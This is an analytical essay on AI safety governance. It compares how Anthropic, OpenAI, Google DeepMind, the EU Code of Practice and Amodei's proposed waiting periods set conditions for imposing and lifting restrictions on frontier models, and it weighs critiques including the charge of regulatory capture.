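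Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, so it switched on the ASL-3 protections as a provisional precaution and continued testing. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

Companies seldom announce the condition for lifting a restriction when they impose it. Anthropic did, and its condition was based on evidence. Meeting it would have been hard because Anthropic needed a test that could rule out the danger, and the lack of such a test was why it had taken the precaution.

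The question became less important as models improved. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5.1 as having reached a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now promises in its policy to maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", so a safeguard that began as provisional has become the minimum for later models.

### Who can loosen a safeguard

The 2025 commitment lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

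Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The current version, 3.4, dates from July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and the public gets a redacted version.

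If Anthropic loosens a safeguard that it described in one of these reports, it must record the change and, if the change is noteworthy, report it, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports", so the public might learn of it months later. For lasting changes, but not temporary ones, Anthropic should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that the risk does not increase significantly. Neither kind of change needs outside approval. The policy requires an outside review only if a model can largely automate AI research and the redactions hide something important, although the Trust can ask for one at any time.

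The policy also lacks a specific condition for ending a restriction like the one on Mythos Preview, because its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. A halted release can resume once the leaders accept that the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders have no published figure to check that judgement against, as METR found when it asked how OpenAI rated gpt-oss.

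Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed a stricter security standard but called the new governance section thin. It found that the company still relied on "internal judgment with limited external accountability". Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page says the company involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves most of the choice to Google.

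A company can also change the framework itself. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

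The warning was there, but a reader could reasonably have taken "not to train or deploy" as firmer than it turned out to be. A company can end a restriction in its voluntary framework by meeting the exit condition or by rewriting it, and only meeting it is evidence that the risk is low enough.

### When a rival releases a comparable model

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", subject to four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

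Anthropic's policy allows a similar argument. If the risk from AI across the industry is high, Anthropic may still decide to proceed, partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk other models already pose. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected the decision, what good would come of proceeding, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. This procedure is stricter than usual, but the policy does not require Anthropic's safeguards to remain better than its competitors' in that case.

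The reasoning behind these clauses is plausible. Anthropic fears that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that holds back also loses customers and influence, and might prevent very little harm if attackers can use another model.

How little depends on how many attackers can actually switch. Suppose that a would-be attacker has probability $q$ of getting dangerous help from the rival's model and a lower probability $p$ of getting it from the careful company's. A share $s$ of attackers can use either model and choose the easier one. The rest can use only the careful company's. On average, an attacker succeeds with probability

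$$R = sq + (1-s)p.$$

If the careful company weakens its safeguards, so that $p$ rises to $p'$ but stays below $q$, the average rises by

$$\Delta R = (1-s)(p'-p).$$

With illustrative values of 10% for $q$, 1% for $p$ and 8% for $p'$, the weaker safeguards add no risk if every attacker can switch to the rival's model. If only 70% can, the average chance of success rises from 7.3% to 9.4%, even though the careful company is still safer than its rival. OpenAI's third condition is the right one to impose because it concerns this increase. However, OpenAI does not say how large an increase would be "meaningful" or who outside the company would check the estimate.

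The argument is strongest when the rival has published a model's weights, since nobody can withdraw them, and much weaker when the model is hosted. Suppose the rival repairs its safeguards a month later, cutting attackers' chance of success with its model from 10% to 1%. Attackers who can choose will then use the model from the company that relaxed its safeguards, where their chance is 8%. If that company had kept its original safeguards, their chance would be 1%. OpenAI's four conditions do not include restoring the old safeguards when the reason for relaxing them disappears. Anthropic's regular reports at least give it an occasion to reconsider.

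OpenAI's fourth condition protects against a race to the bottom. If every company followed it, none would become less safe than the weakest developer. But they could all drop close to that level, so one careless company could lower the standard for everyone. Marginal-risk arguments for open weights have a similar problem, because the baseline they compare against can rise.

Anthropic has also made two promises that depend on its competitors and apply only to models able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. First, if it has a clear lead, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The delay can therefore end because a rival has narrowed the gap, even if Anthropic's model has not been shown to be safer. The second promise applies only if all relevant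 competitors have strong safety measures, so a single competitor without them is enough to void it. When it applies, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures and delay until it can.

Conditional promises like these can still help because they give other companies a reason to demonstrate good safeguards, since Anthropic would then have to do the same. An unconditional promise gives them no such reason. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". A company that invokes a rival's release should therefore be able to name the rival's model, show that attackers can use it instead, and commit to restoring its safeguards if that changes. Without this evidence, the clause mostly lets a company follow its competitors.

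### The EU Code of Practice and graded responses

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using such a model only after determining that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Before proceeding, it must add any safeguards needed and assess the risks again.

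Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, and update it if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Such reasons might include a serious incident or the discovery that a safeguard is easier to defeat than expected. The Code therefore allows for a restriction to be lifted after a new assessment and restored in light of new evidence.

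The developer still chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement, as under the company frameworks, but a regulator sees its reasoning. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power under the AI Act to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that fails to comply. A developer would find it harder to use a rival's release as a justification under the Code, because it has to judge the risks from its own model, and another company's release of something worse does not by itself make those risks acceptable.

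The Code gives developers several possible responses but little guidance on choosing among them. *Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes graded limits that let a developer match the restriction to the incident. It calls for companies to plan these responses beforehand, monitor the model after release, and follow up after an incident.

One proposal for the most serious cases is a moratorium that ends only when an independent review approves redeployment. Continued monitoring could bring a restriction back, at whatever level the new evidence justifies. Adjustable restrictions suit incidents like the Fable 5 bypass better than a choice between full access and none. The company could have blocked one kind of request while the reviewers worked, and ordinary users would hardly have noticed. The proposal depends on companies monitoring well, because an undetected incident would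 not lead to a correction.

### Amodei's waiting periods

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a restriction that would end on a fixed date. His November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined US legislation for the leading AI companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could use "a well-defined administrative process" to block releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk.

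The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The restriction would end when the time ran out, unless a qualified agency extended it. It would begin again automatically with the next significantly more capable model.

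Amodei also wanted thresholds at which the government would block training or release until safety and security had improved enough. Lifting the block would depend on evidence, with the usual difficulty of deciding what counts as enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he preferred this approach to limits on computing power because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause was warranted.

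Anthropic had already adopted several restrictions of its own.

| What Anthropic restricted | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers for detecting misuse |
| Pre-training (the first main stage of training) of its next model | January 2027 at the earliest, and later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
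| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | The passing of 14 days after training |

News reports differ on what the company delayed by six weeks. CyberScoop says it was the model's release, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) say it was pre-training. Training is more likely, because Amodei discusses the pause on releases separately and gives no end date for it.

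The pause on releases resembles the April restriction on Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", but he did not state that standard in the passage announcing the pause. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access similar to an employee's. If Anthropic stated a standard, these evaluators would be well placed to report whether the classifiers had met it.

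### How much time a wait would buy

Critics of the plan mostly asked whether the waits were long enough. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate when AI would greatly exceed human abilities. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed that point by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every major new model starts another one. But each wait adds less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

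Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his proposal would add four months.

Lifland (2026) reported similar results for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two analyses use related versions of one forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stressed that the uncertainty was large.

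Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. For illustration, he assumed that six more generations of models would reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and Lifland thought practising it was worthwhile.

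Other critics would use a different exit condition. Lifland thinks companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, and should not build the most dangerous systems until they know with high confidence how to do so safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which adjusts the speed of development to how well institutions can cope, but says nobody yet knows how to put it into practice. The disagreement is partly about what companies would do during a pause. Resuming is safer than continuing would have been if the pause produces better safeguards, but it may not be if the pause mainly gives less careful competitors time to catch up.

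OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits on new models, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says developers would respect the limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". The proposal combines a measurable limit with an evidence-based condition for lifting it, though the milestone still needs defining. Larsen and colleagues preferred some alternatives because a developer could build a very capable model while keeping its perplexity artificially poor. A company has less reason to manipulate a wait measured in days, but it could dispute whether a new model is "significantly" more capable and so requires a wait at all.

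annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a more precise way to run the clock. The developer would file a short digital fingerprint of a model version with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The law might begin with 10 days and gradually raise the number to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then have to confirm or revoke the exception. The fingerprint proves which version the developer tested, so it could not swap in a different one when the wait ended.

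A timed wait avoids arguments over whether the evidence is good enough, because it ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. This is also its main weakness, since a sixty-day wait ends on schedule even if reviewers neglect the testing. The wait protects people only if reviewers use it and someone can extend it when they find something serious.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called the November plan regulatory capture. The charge is that a leading company is asking for safety rules that it can afford but smaller competitors cannot, so that the rules protect its position.

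Sacks had made a broader accusation in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned about extinction. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks said safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

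The charge of regulatory capture is worth taking seriously because rich companies can more easily pay for outside evaluators and repeated risk assessments, and because Anthropic would help shape rules that its competitors must follow. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also notes the rise, along with growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community. One morning's trading does not show why investors bought the shares, but the rise makes the restrictions look less like a pure sacrifice.

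The details of the plan answer part of the objection. In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small start-up would be exempt. The waiting period might even help competitors if it applied only to models that advance the industry's frontier, because the leading company would have to wait while others caught up. If it applied instead to any model much better than the same company's previous one, every company near the frontier would have to wait, and the leader would keep more of its advantage. Congress would need to define carefully which models the waiting period covers.

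Amodei also argues that complying with a federal AI law should not protect companies from liability, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it calls for regulation. His motives are hard to establish and matter less than who would decide when restrictions are lifted. Sacks's case would be strong if established companies chose the tests and could delay a competitor's approval, but much weaker if an independent agency applied a published standard and gave every company the same deadline. Sacks prefers to leave safety to the developers, which would let them decide when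 to lift their own restrictions.

### The superintelligence statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, organised in October 2025, sets the most demanding condition for lifting a restriction. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

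Scientists can judge the first condition, whether a method of control is likely to work. They have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept, and the second condition leaves that to the public. The dispute over gain-of-function research might have been easier to resolve if officials had separated these two questions from the start.

The statement is a few sentences long and does not say who would measure consensus, how large a majority counts as broad, or whether one favourable poll would be enough. It also does not say whether the prohibition would return if scientists changed their minds or public support collapsed, though by then the decision to lift it might be impossible to reverse.

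Scientific consensus may also be out of reach. Experts still disagree about the value of gain-of-function research after more than a decade. If AI researchers remain as divided, the condition for lifting the prohibition will never be met. Supporters can reply that a technology that might escape human control should stay prohibited in that case, and that deep disagreement among experts is itself a reason to wait. Opponents would answer that people could die during the delay from diseases the technology could have cured. The statement puts the whole burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, which is easier to justify for an irreversible step than for the release of a hosted model.

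### Deadlines, courts and renewal

The Center for American Progress said the events of June 2026 created a de facto licensing system, and it has called for disclosure and judicial review of such restrictions. Disclosure has to come first in practice, since a company cannot challenge reasons it has never seen. A court could then end a restriction that lacked a legal basis or adequate grounds, and the government could reimpose it through a lawful decision with better evidence.

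Courts are slow compared with the pace of AI releases. The June export controls ended a week after Anthropic's customer sued, before any ruling. Judges also know little about jailbreaks and would probably defer to officials on the technical facts. Judicial review is more useful against a restriction that lasts for months, or officials who ignore their own procedure, than against a mistaken order that lasts two weeks.

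An expiry date protects companies sooner, because the government has to act to keep the restriction in place. The second gain-of-function suspension had no expiry date, so it continued when OSTP missed its deadline.

But if there are too few reviewers, automatic expiry could let a dangerous model return untested. Amodei's agency could prevent this by lengthening the wait, but a power to extend it "substantially" could also turn 60 days into an indefinite ban. The law could, for example, limit each extension to 30 days and require the agency to publish its reasons and list the missing evidence. Officials could then keep a restriction for as long as the evidence required, but they would have to justify it every month.
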